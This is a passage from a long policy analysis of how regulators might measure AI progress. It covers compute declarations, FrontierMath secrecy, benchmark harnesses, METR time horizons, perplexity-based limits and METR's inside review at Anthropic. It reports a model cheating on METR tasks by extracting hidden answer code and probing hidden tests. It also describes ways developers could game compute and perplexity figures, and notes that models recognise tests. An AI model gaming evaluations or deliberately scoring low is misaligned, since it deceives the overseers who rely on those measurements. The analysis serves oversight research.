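Under a separate Commission rule, a company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, or about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP for a model trained with 5 × 10^26. If the modifier does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk falls to a third of 10^25 FLOP, which is 50 times lower in this example. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore create legal duties for customers who modify its model,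 and they would have good reason to look for a public estimate.

### An invented model near the threshold

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 13 trillion tokens. An older model with 200 billion parameters generated five trillion tokens, and the developer included the best one trillion in the 13 trillion. During reinforcement learning, the new model generates five trillion tokens of attempts and trains on one trillion of them. The developer also abandons one run.

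Writing text costs 2 FLOP per parameter and token, and training costs 6. Recomputation during the main run adds another 2.

| Work | FLOP | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 7.8 × 10^24 | Counts | Counts |
| Older model writes text | 2.0 × 10^24 | Counts | No rule |
| New model makes attempts | 1.0 × 10^24 | Probably counts | No rule |
| Training on the attempts | 0.6 × 10^24 | Counts | Counts |
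| Abandoned run | 3.0 × 10^24 | Excluded | Excluded |
| Recomputation | 2.6 × 10^24 | Excluded | Excluded |
| Training the older model (40 trillion tokens) | 48 × 10^24 | Excluded | No rule |

Under the Commission's guidelines, the total is 1.14 × 10^25 FLOP, so the developer must notify, and would have to even if the attempts did not count. Under the Forum's principles, the work that clearly counts comes to 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. The Forum does not forbid a developer from adding the two items of writing, which would make the totals equal. In the United States, the model is far below 10^26 even if every row counts.

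The developer could also bring its total below 10^25 under the Commission's rules. If it published the text the older model generated, the 2.0 × 10^24 used to generate it would no longer count, and the total would be 9.4 × 10^24. Or it could describe the four trillion rejected tokens as a failed data-generation experiment, which the Commission excludes, rather than as discarded samples, which it includes. The total would then be 9.8 × 10^24. Even if the developer classified every operation correctly, an estimate of 8.8 × 10^24 would be within the permitted 30% of the true figure.

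### Whether to rely on the developer's figure

The best argument for declarations is that only the developer has the logs. Even a good outside estimate can be wrong by a factor of 3, so a declaration accurate to within 30% is a large improvement. In the earlier example, a rule lets compute double each year and a developer's compute grows fivefold. If two declarations are each accurate to within 30%, the growth calculated from them is wrong by a factor of at most 1.9. The developer would have to declare growth of at least 2.7-fold, so the breach would be visible after one year instead of two.

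But the developer also has the most to gain from a favourable figure, and it chooses the method and decides which runs count as failures. Outright lies seem the smaller danger, since a whistleblower could expose one and a very large one would show up against public estimates. Favourable classification is harder to detect, and in the invented example it was enough to avoid notification. Under the AI Act, developers are most tempted to do this when their compute is just above 10^25 FLOP. A developer whose model used 5 × 10^26 FLOP would still be far above the threshold after lowering its figure by 20%. Under a limit on growth, every developer would be tempted, including those with the largest models, because each percentage point would matter.

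Even exact declarations would not be a reliable guide to capability, because the link between training compute and capability is weakening, particularly for compute spent on pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of data. GPT-5's lead over GPT-4.5 is one example. Counting reinforcement learning solves part of the problem, but it does not account for distillation, where a small model can owe much of its ability to a larger one whose training does not count. The totals also exclude the compute that a reasoning model uses to answer questions after its release. The European Commission itself calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

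Defenders of thresholds reply that compute only has to show which models deserve a closer look. The Frontier Model Forum would prefer thresholds based on capabilities, but it accepts compute for now as one of several triggers for evaluating a model directly. The AI Act works roughly this way, since a provider can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate models that fall below the threshold. Developers can also estimate compute before training starts, when there is no finished model to test. The weakness is that the provider of an efficient model below the threshold has no duty to notify the Commission, which then has to find out about the model in some other way.

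This reply is convincing for a law that selects models for examination, because the examination can correct a poor choice. It is much less convincing for a limit on compute growth, where compliance depends on the declared figure itself and no later test of the model would show that the figure was wrong.

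## Private test sets and capability scores

A limit on capability would avoid disputes over which operations count as training, but it would depend on test scores, which are unreliable if the developer has seen the answers. Models train on text from all over the internet, so a question published with its solution can end up in the training data. The model may then recall the answer instead of working it out. Evaluators guard against this by keeping test material, called a held-out test set, away from developers. Whoever holds that material decides who may check it, and can favour one developer by letting it see more than the others.

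### OpenAI's ownership of FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a collection of several hundred mathematics problems, nearly all unpublished, that professional mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take days. A model taking the test can run Python code while it works. It submits a short program, and a computer checks the output against the stored answer.

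Epoch AI announced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024. On 20 December, the day OpenAI announced its o3 model, a new version of the FrontierMath paper acknowledged OpenAI's support. The following month, in a LessWrong post titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a user complained that many of the mathematicians had not known about the connection. Epoch AI had told them to keep the problems out of email and online editors to prevent leaks.

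Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out its terms with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the statements and solutions for all but a set of 50. That set was still in preparation, and OpenAI would receive only the statements. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions or answers to anyone else.

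Epoch AI accepted much of the criticism. Its contract required OpenAI's permission before Epoch could publicly name it as the sponsor, and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI wrote in a comment on the LessWrong post that Epoch should have negotiated harder. The contract allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but Epoch told only some of them.

Besiroglu said OpenAI, which had access to the problems, had verbally agreed not to train on them. A contributing mathematician replied that even a written agreement would not be very reassuring, because it was unclear how anyone could check it. Other commenters pointed out that OpenAI could benefit without training on the problems. It could run FrontierMath on many experimental models and keep whichever changes raised the score, which would fit the resulting model to the test.

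The 50 withheld solutions were supposed to settle such doubts. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed the score OpenAI had announced for o3 but said that Epoch AI "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on the new set. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objected that OpenAI would still see the problem statements. His objection was reasonable, since a company with the statements could pay mathematicians to solve them.

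Epoch AI got better terms for Tier 4, a later set of 50 research-level problems. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems with their solutions, while Epoch AI kept the other 20 to itself. If OpenAI had trained on the problems it had, its models would probably do better on those than on the rest. In at least one of two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 problems it could not have seen (25%) and three of the other 28 (11%). These numbers are too small to prove much, but they show no sign that OpenAI trained on the problems it had.

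The check works only while models still fail many of the problems. A model that solves nearly all of them will score about the same on both parts, whether or not it has seen the solutions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on Tier 4.

### Errors nobody outside could find

Keeping questions secret also means that few people can check them for mistakes. In May 2026, a year and a half after the launch of *FrontierMath*, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in Tiers 1-4. On 12 June it released a new version with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350.

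Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose across the board and the rankings stayed broadly similar. The corrections therefore matter less for comparing models than for measuring growth. A regulator that compared a 2025 score on the old version with a 2026 score on the new one would count the increase caused by the corrections as progress. Epoch AI has added scores on the new version for some earlier models, which is the right remedy, but it requires access to the old models or a record of their answers.

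Developers sometimes find errors in benchmarks themselves. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark that companies had long competed on. The audit examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. The 138 problems made up 27.6% of the benchmark, so at least 16% of the whole benchmark was faulty. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a good measure of coding ability.

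A developer has the staff and the model outputs to do this work well, and the finding about training data was unflattering to the industry. But an audit of problems that models fail will find tests that are too strict and mostly miss tests that are too lenient, because models pass those. If a developer does all the auditing, the corrections will tend to raise scores.

Test makers can avoid both secrecy and faulty answer keys by using problems that nobody has solved. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* presents 68 open problems for which a model must write its proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each proof. There is no answer to leak, and anyone can confirm a success. But someone still has to translate each problem into Lean correctly. AI translated 18 of the 68, and Epoch AI warns that its staff are not Lean experts. The approach is also hard to extend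 beyond mathematics, since most tasks have no such checker.

### One model, two harnesses

Two evaluators can get different scores even with the same questions and a correct answer key. When Epoch AI ran OpenAI's o3-mini on FrontierMath, the model scored 11%, less than OpenAI had reported. A comment in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* lists possible reasons, including extra compute, tools and taking a majority vote over many attempts, but Epoch AI did not know which applied.

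ARC-AGI-3 shows how much the harness alone can matter. The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the benchmark, gives models a series of simple turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal, and the score depends on how many actions it needs compared with human players. On the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the foundation published results from two harnesses. With its Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, a step known as compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and costs (to the nearest $1,000):

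| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,000) | 98.4% ($18,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,000) | 98.4% ($19,000) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) |
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |

With OpenAI's features on and reasoning switched off, Astra still scored 34 points more than it did at maximum effort on the Standard harness.

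OpenAI had already argued in July that the Standard harness was unfair to its models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness threw away the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Since ChatGPT uses both settings, OpenAI considers the higher score closer to the performance customers get.

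ARC Prize treats the Standard result as the one to compare across companies because every company's model gets the same minimal interface. It also thinks a truly general AI should be able to solve the games with that interface. It now publishes both results, clearly labelled.

Each side is right about one use of the scores. A regulator should use the adapter score to judge what a model can do for its users, but to measure growth it needs scores from the same harness at both dates. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the Standard harness, so Astra's like-for-like gain was about 55 points. Many reports compared that 7.8% with Astra's adapter score of 99.9%, a gain of 92 points. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage did this. Under a rule that limits future growth to a fraction of past growth, the mistake would raise the limit by two-thirds.

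The Standard harness is not perfectly neutral either, because it probably most handicaps models that were trained to rely on stored reasoning. But ARC Prize controls the harness and can keep it fixed. ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning that the Provider Adapter carries from one move to the next, and a company could change its own features between two tests.

### Putting different tests on one scale

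Benchmarks wear out as models approach full marks, so a baseline covering several years has to combine old tests with new ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this with a method from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI gives each model a capability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *α*, and relates them as follows:

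expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. Turning the formula round gives the capability that a score *p* implies:

*C* = *D* + ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) / *α*

In Epoch AI's example, two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. Suppose model A was tested only on WeirdML and scored 59%, while model B was tested only on ARC-AGI and scored 72%.

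- For A, ln(0.59 / 0.41) is 0.364. Dividing by 0.08 gives 4.6, so *C* is about 150.
- For B, ln(0.72 / 0.28) is 0.944. Dividing by 0.21 gives 4.5, so *C* is also about 150.

The two models come out equal although they shared no test and their scores differ by 13 points.

Nobody knows the difficulties and slopes in advance, so Epoch AI estimates them together with the capabilities, using models tested on several of the benchmarks to link the benchmarks to one another. Epoch AI's *Overview* reports 41 benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

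Because the estimates depend on each other, new results can change old scores. Suppose later tests of other models change the estimate of ARC-AGI's difficulty to 147.4. Model B's score then moves from 150 to 152, although it has not been tested again. A real model's score would usually move less, because Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results for each model. Its *FAQ* describes the shifts as slight.

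Even a slight shift in scores can change whether a developer complies with a rule. In the earlier example of a rule that halves growth, past growth of 15 points gave a limit of 7.5, and a developer that gained 7 points complied. If model B was the starting point of the reference period, the shift in its score from 150 to 152 reduces past growth to 13 and the limit to 6.5, which puts the developer in breach. A regulator could avoid this by freezing the data and the code on the day it sets the baseline. However, models eventually score near the maximum on frozen benchmarks, so the regulator would have to decide in advance when and how to replace those benchmarks.

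The index also depends partly on scores that developers choose to report. Epoch AI acknowledges that these may be selective and balances them with its own tests and independent leaderboards, which publish results whether good or bad. Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the method, though Epoch AI keeps full rights over the index. Anthropic computes its own version, the AECI, to include unreleased models.

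A single number also hides differences between fields. On 16 September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, Astra led the index with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. On the institute's software engineering index, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. For those worried that AI will automate AI research, the software index may be the better baseline.

### Time horizons and their ceiling

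METR, an organisation that tests how well AI systems can work on their own, reports capability as a time horizon, usually at a 50% success rate, which is easier to grasp than an index score. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it relies on estimates.
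2. It runs the model six times on each task.
3. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated.
4. METR fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. On an earlier set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

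The tasks are now too easy to measure the best models reliably. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but since May METR has warned that any figure above 16 hours is unreliable. When a model succeeds at most of the long tasks, its estimated 50% point depends on a few results and on the assumptions used to fit the curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing one statistical mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected older ones less. Because such a mistake affects recent models more, it distorts the estimated growth rate as well as the horizons themselves.

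GPT-5.6 Sol produced a much larger problem in June. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. In one task the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions included code designed to reveal the hidden tests. METR calculated the 50% horizon under three scoring rules:

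| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Every row uses the same model and the same runs. Counting cheating as success is hard to defend if the aim is to measure skill at the task. Counting it as failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks, which explains the very wide interval.

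The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, or roughly four and a half doublings. *Time Horizon 1.1* put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, so the gap between scoring rules equals more than a year of progress. The scores are also open to gaming. METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Under the standard rule, a developer could raise its model's measured horizon by training it to cheat less, without making it any more capable.

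METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models, based on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Because its own test had failed, an independent measurer had to rely partly on the developer's numbers. OpenAI also had the right to review the report before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

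No better measurement exists for the newest models. METR last added to its log of published horizons on 8 May, with an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, by another group, tries to estimate a different measure, Astra's horizon on tasks it must answer without writing out its reasoning. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, while GPT-5.5 did so on 4, so the fitted curve is becoming less suitable for this measure as well.

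### What a second body would need

Checking a capability figure can mean recalculating it from the original results, running the same test again, or building a new test of the same ability. Recalculation is the easiest, but it would not reveal a fault in the original runs. METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, so anyone can apply a different scoring rule or curve to its runs. Epoch AI's code for the ECI is also public, and *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* describes how outsiders rebuilt the index and extended it to measure four abilities instead of one.

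Rerunning a test requires the questions, the current answer key, the harness, the token limit, the rule on cheating and the exact version of the model. ARC Prize's testing software and 25 of its games are public, which is why OpenAI could find the two settings that lowered its model's score. FrontierMath has only 12 public problems, and a second body would need OpenAI's consent to see the private problems that OpenAI commissioned. A company being measured can therefore block a check on its own score or a rival's. Republishing a score does not check it. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* takes its values directly from METR, so a number that appears on both sites comes from a single measurement.

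A new test is the strongest check, because it doesn't share the old test's errors or leaks, but it is the most expensive. A commenter on the LessWrong post used job advertisements to make a rough guess that FrontierMath cost between $400,000 and $2 million. That is small compared with Coefficient Giving's grants to Epoch AI, and a government could easily afford it.

Research groups like these are good candidates to produce capability baselines. They have the expertise to write hard tests, and they can apply one method to every company's models, which no developer can credibly do for its rivals. But they often need a developer's money, early access or permission to publish. The FrontierMath case suggests that at least the money could come from elsewhere, and a funder with no model of its own would have had no reason to ask for the answers.

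## OpenAI's proposal to compare models by perplexity

Capability tests become less useful as models improve, and their scores depend on the harness. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed measuring how well a model predicts text before it has learned to follow instructions or use tools. This needs no harness and may stay useful for longer. His post, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, disclosed figures that AI companies normally keep secret and suggested that developers agree on limits based on such figures. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* noted that neither the post nor the press coverage mentioned any other developer agreeing to this.

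### How to calculate perplexity

During pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. This produces a base model, which has not yet gone through reinforcement learning or other training stages. Perplexity measures how well the base model predicts the next token.

At each point in a test text, the base model gives every possible next token a probability. The evaluator looks up the probability of the token that actually came next, takes the negative natural logarithm, and averages the results over the whole text, as Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains. For *N* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ:

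log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*

Researchers also call this number the cross-entropy loss, or just the loss. Perplexity itself is *e* raised to that power.

If the text is "save the file", each word is one token, and the model gives the three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, the negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 0.22 and 1.39. Their average, 0.77, is the log-perplexity. The perplexity is *e*^0.77, or about 2.15, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.15 equally likely tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a log-perplexity of 0.

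### Pachocki's figures and the proposed limit

OpenAI measures its base models on code from its internal codebase, which it keeps out of training. The third column of the table converts Pachocki's figures into the probability that a model typically assigns to the correct token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Ability that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
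| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | about 0.76 | 47% | New results on open mathematics problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Unknown |

Pachocki expects another large change in the last of these ranges but does not claim to know what it will be. He wants developers to commit to "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for misconduct in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. PYMNTS pointed out that he did not set a first limit or a date.

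He considers this urgent because AI may soon speed up research on pre-training. He thinks a burst of advances is conceivable as early as 2027, and doubts that work on monitoring would keep up.

A limit on pre-training suits this worry fairly well. People can read the reasoning a model writes down, but a stronger base model can do more reasoning without writing it down. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, accepts this point, according to the Chinese outlet IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Developers could also stop before crossing a limit, because they can measure log-perplexity during a training run, while most capability tests need a finished model.

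Perplexity also reflects efficiency gains that a limit on training compute misses. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. If Anthropic counts operations as California and New York do, those models fall below both states' thresholds, even though some of them were among the most capable in the world.

### An acceleration that depends on nine months of data

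OpenAI's chart covers 13 models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to it. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

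The limit would therefore depend heavily on the reference period. Under a rule that halved the past rate, developers could lower their log-perplexity by 0.011 a year if the reference period was 2022 to 2025, and by 0.078 a year if it began in February 2026.

Pachocki attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small.

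thezvi also mentions a possible problem with tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. If the new one put 5% more text into each token, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would score about 0.96 instead of 0.91. Progress up to 2025 would then look slower than it was, and the later acceleration would look sharper.

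### Why Microsoft's score is comparable and others are not

Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, soon reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for a model called MAI-2 Base, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The figures are directly comparable because Microsoft used OpenAI's test set, with OpenAI's permission, and its model has the same tokenizer as OpenAI's.

Suleyman called this access "a special case", and the companies' relationship explains why. Microsoft is a shareholder in OpenAI, its main cloud partner, and a licensee of its technology until 2032, according to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026). Microsoft's result is a second use of the test, but with these ties the company is hardly an independent check on OpenAI.

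Exame also reports that Microsoft pre-trained the model, called MAI-Base-2, on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 GPUs for 38 days. Assuming 40% utilisation and the chip speed used earlier for OpenAI's Abilene site, that is about 10^26 FLOP. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training compute on the horizontal axis, and an outsider could use this estimate to plot a rough point for at least this model.

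Most rivals use different tokenizers, which makes their scores misleading. A tokenizer with longer tokens gives the model fewer predictions to make, but each one covers more text and is usually harder. Evaluators can correct for this by converting the score into bits per byte, the average error for each byte of text:

bits per byte = log-perplexity / (ln 2 × bytes per token)

Suppose model A has a log-perplexity of 0.80 with 4 bytes per token, and model B has 0.85 with 4.5 bytes per token.

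- For A, 0.80 / (0.693 × 4) is 0.2885 bits per byte.
- For B, 0.85 / (0.693 × 4.5) is 0.2725 bits per byte.

B looks worse per token but predicts the same text better. A rule that forbade log-perplexity below 0.82 would stop A and allow B. For this reason, Suleyman expects developers to need bits per byte. Taylor and McCoy, in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, propose another way to adjust for tokenizers. They found that Meta's Llama Scout, after the adjustment, did substantially worse than models with far fewer active parameters.

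Neither correction accounts for differences in training data. A model trained mostly on code will predict code better than an equally capable model trained mostly on books. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models on different collections of text and compared them on benchmarks because they considered a fixed test text useless for that purpose. OpenAI's codebase probably favours OpenAI's models, particularly if their training data include other code by the same engineers. Pachocki concedes that code is a poor measure of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they were trained on.

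On 4 December Anthropic published its own loss curve, from Claude 1 to its latest internal models. thezvi had thought securities law might keep the company silent until 14 December, because it had recently listed its shares. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared, because Anthropic used its own data and units. Google does not appear to have published figures by then.

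The curves are still useful without a common scale. thezvi argues that the change from one model to the next within a company matters most at first. A limit on each developer's own rate would require measuring only that change, while a shared ceiling such as 0.70 requires a common test.

### What the score leaves out

Kaplan published Anthropic's curve together with an argument against relying on it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as the basis for a limit. The main one is that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable while its log-perplexity hardly moves. He compared OpenAI's figures with the models' scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

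| Model | Log-perplexity | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 despite nearly equal losses.

Pachocki had listed this weakness himself. In his view, pre-training creates a model's abilities and the later stages mostly bring them out, so perplexity indicates future abilities even if it misses current ones. That is a good reason to track it, but the table suggests that a limit would have to rely heavily on the "other measurements" in his proposal, which he did not specify.

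Kaplan's other two drawbacks concern how developers would respond. According to a summary of his argument in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, they could worsen a model's perplexity without weakening the model, and so evade a limit while giving up almost nothing. They might also shift effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Its larger models also had lower misalignment scores in its automated tests, falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that these scores are harder to interpret because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

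Another problem is that nobody knows how low the score can go. Part of any text is unpredictable, so even a perfect model would not reach 0. If the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the avoidable error. If the floor is 0.30, it removes only about a sixth. Pachocki expects smaller improvements to bring larger gains in ability as models approach the floor. A fixed limit on how far the score may fall each year would then allow larger gains in ability over time.

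Low perplexity also does not prove that a model has any particular skill. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that a model with lower perplexity can be less accurate, because perplexity also rewards confidence. For example, on two yes-or-no questions, one model might give the right answer a probability of 0.51 each time. It gets both right, with a log-perplexity of 0.67. Another might give the right answers probabilities of 0.99 and 0.40. It gets one wrong, but its log-perplexity is lower, at 0.46.

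Pachocki accepts that perplexity does not correspond to a task anyone cares about, but he values it because progress on it has repeatedly brought abilities nobody was testing for. Raschka is struck by how well it still tracks models' practical performance. But thezvi points out that nearly everything about AI has improved over the same years, so the correlation does not show that lower perplexity caused the jump in mathematics. With 13 models from one company, it would be hard to separate the effect of lower perplexity from that of the other improvements.

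### Who could hold a common test text

The usual risk in a capability test is that developers see the questions and score too well. Under a limit on perplexity, developers would want to score badly, and they could do so without seeing the text. A developer could reduce every probability its model reports for a correct token by 5%, which would raise its log-perplexity by about 0.05. A model at 0.69 would then appear to be at 0.74 and escape a limit that applies below 0.70. Whoever holds the test text therefore has to protect it and also make sure that the answers come from the real model.

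Letting OpenAI run the comparisons itself would be quickest, because it already has a text and years of results. But it could refuse access to a rival, replace the text when that suited it, or choose one that made its own models look less advanced. It would also have to give competitors its source code or ask them to send it their base models, and neither seems likely between OpenAI and Anthropic.

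A consortium such as the Frontier Model Forum could ask each member for a secret portion of text and base each model's score only on the other members' portions. If a model did suspiciously well on its own company's portion, the other members would have some evidence that the company had trained on it. The members would see each other's texts when they ran the test, so they would need new ones for every round. They would also all benefit from a lenient limit. If they filled half the text with random strings that no model can predict, an improvement of 0.06 on the rest would show up as only 0.03 overall. Companies outside the consortium, including Chinese ones, would have little reason to trust the result.

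An institute with no model to sell could commission fresh text of many kinds, test models on it, and report the results in bits per byte. It would have to keep sponsors from owning the text, whereas Epoch AI let its sponsor own the FrontierMath questions. Staff could still leak the text, and if the institute sent it to developers to run the tests themselves, every developer would have a copy and could report a false score. Replacing the text each year would make scores from different years impossible to compare unless developers kept their old base models for the institute to retest.

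The text is safest if the body that holds it also runs the test and publishes only the score. Scoring ten million tokens with a model that has 80 billion active parameters takes about 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP, which is negligible compared with the compute used to train the model. The difficulty is giving the body access to the models. If developers hand over their base models, a theft from the body would do far more damage than a leaked test. If the body instead sends the text through a developer's own servers, the developer can record it, and can answer with a weaker model or altered probabilities. A sealed computer on the developer's premises would reduce both risks if each side could inspect it.

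Even then, the developer could submit the wrong model for testing, or could have trained the right one to score badly, for example by leaving most of the code data for a later training stage. Detecting this requires training records and someone who can interpret them. Kaplan proposes that embedded auditors verify the figures for models that outsiders cannot access, and METR has already had some access to Anthropic's pre-training metrics.

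## METR's measurement of progress inside Anthropic

Only someone inside a developer can settle most of the doubts about loss curves and test scores. METR had previously measured time horizons from outside, but in 2026 a small team from METR had inside access at Anthropic for eleven weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because its researchers were using AI. Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence before publication.

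### Eleven weeks of access

The team worked from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings on 5 November. It interviewed about 15 employees. Two Anthropic researchers also met with the team often, collected data for it and did some of the analysis. METR believes these two know more than anyone else at the company about measuring how AI speeds up research. Their help must have saved a lot of time, but it also meant that Anthropic helped select and explain the evidence about itself.

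Anthropic redacted METR's detailed description of the data. A shorter list, which thezvi quotes, includes:

- benchmark scores and index values for unreleased models
- records of algorithmic efficiency in pre-training and reinforcement learning
- training compute in many areas of work
- staff numbers, and which people were behind which advances
- amounts of merged code, spending on AI agents, and staff surveys
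- internal documents on research that AI did by itself

In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive to share with METR, and the interviews excluded certain topics. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models. METR therefore seems to have worked mainly from scores that Anthropic's staff produced, not from its own tests.

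### Twice the earlier pace

METR based its main figure on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the online explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and also draws on Epoch AI's public data. Few results connect the internal and public parts, so a model's AECI is not directly comparable with its public score.

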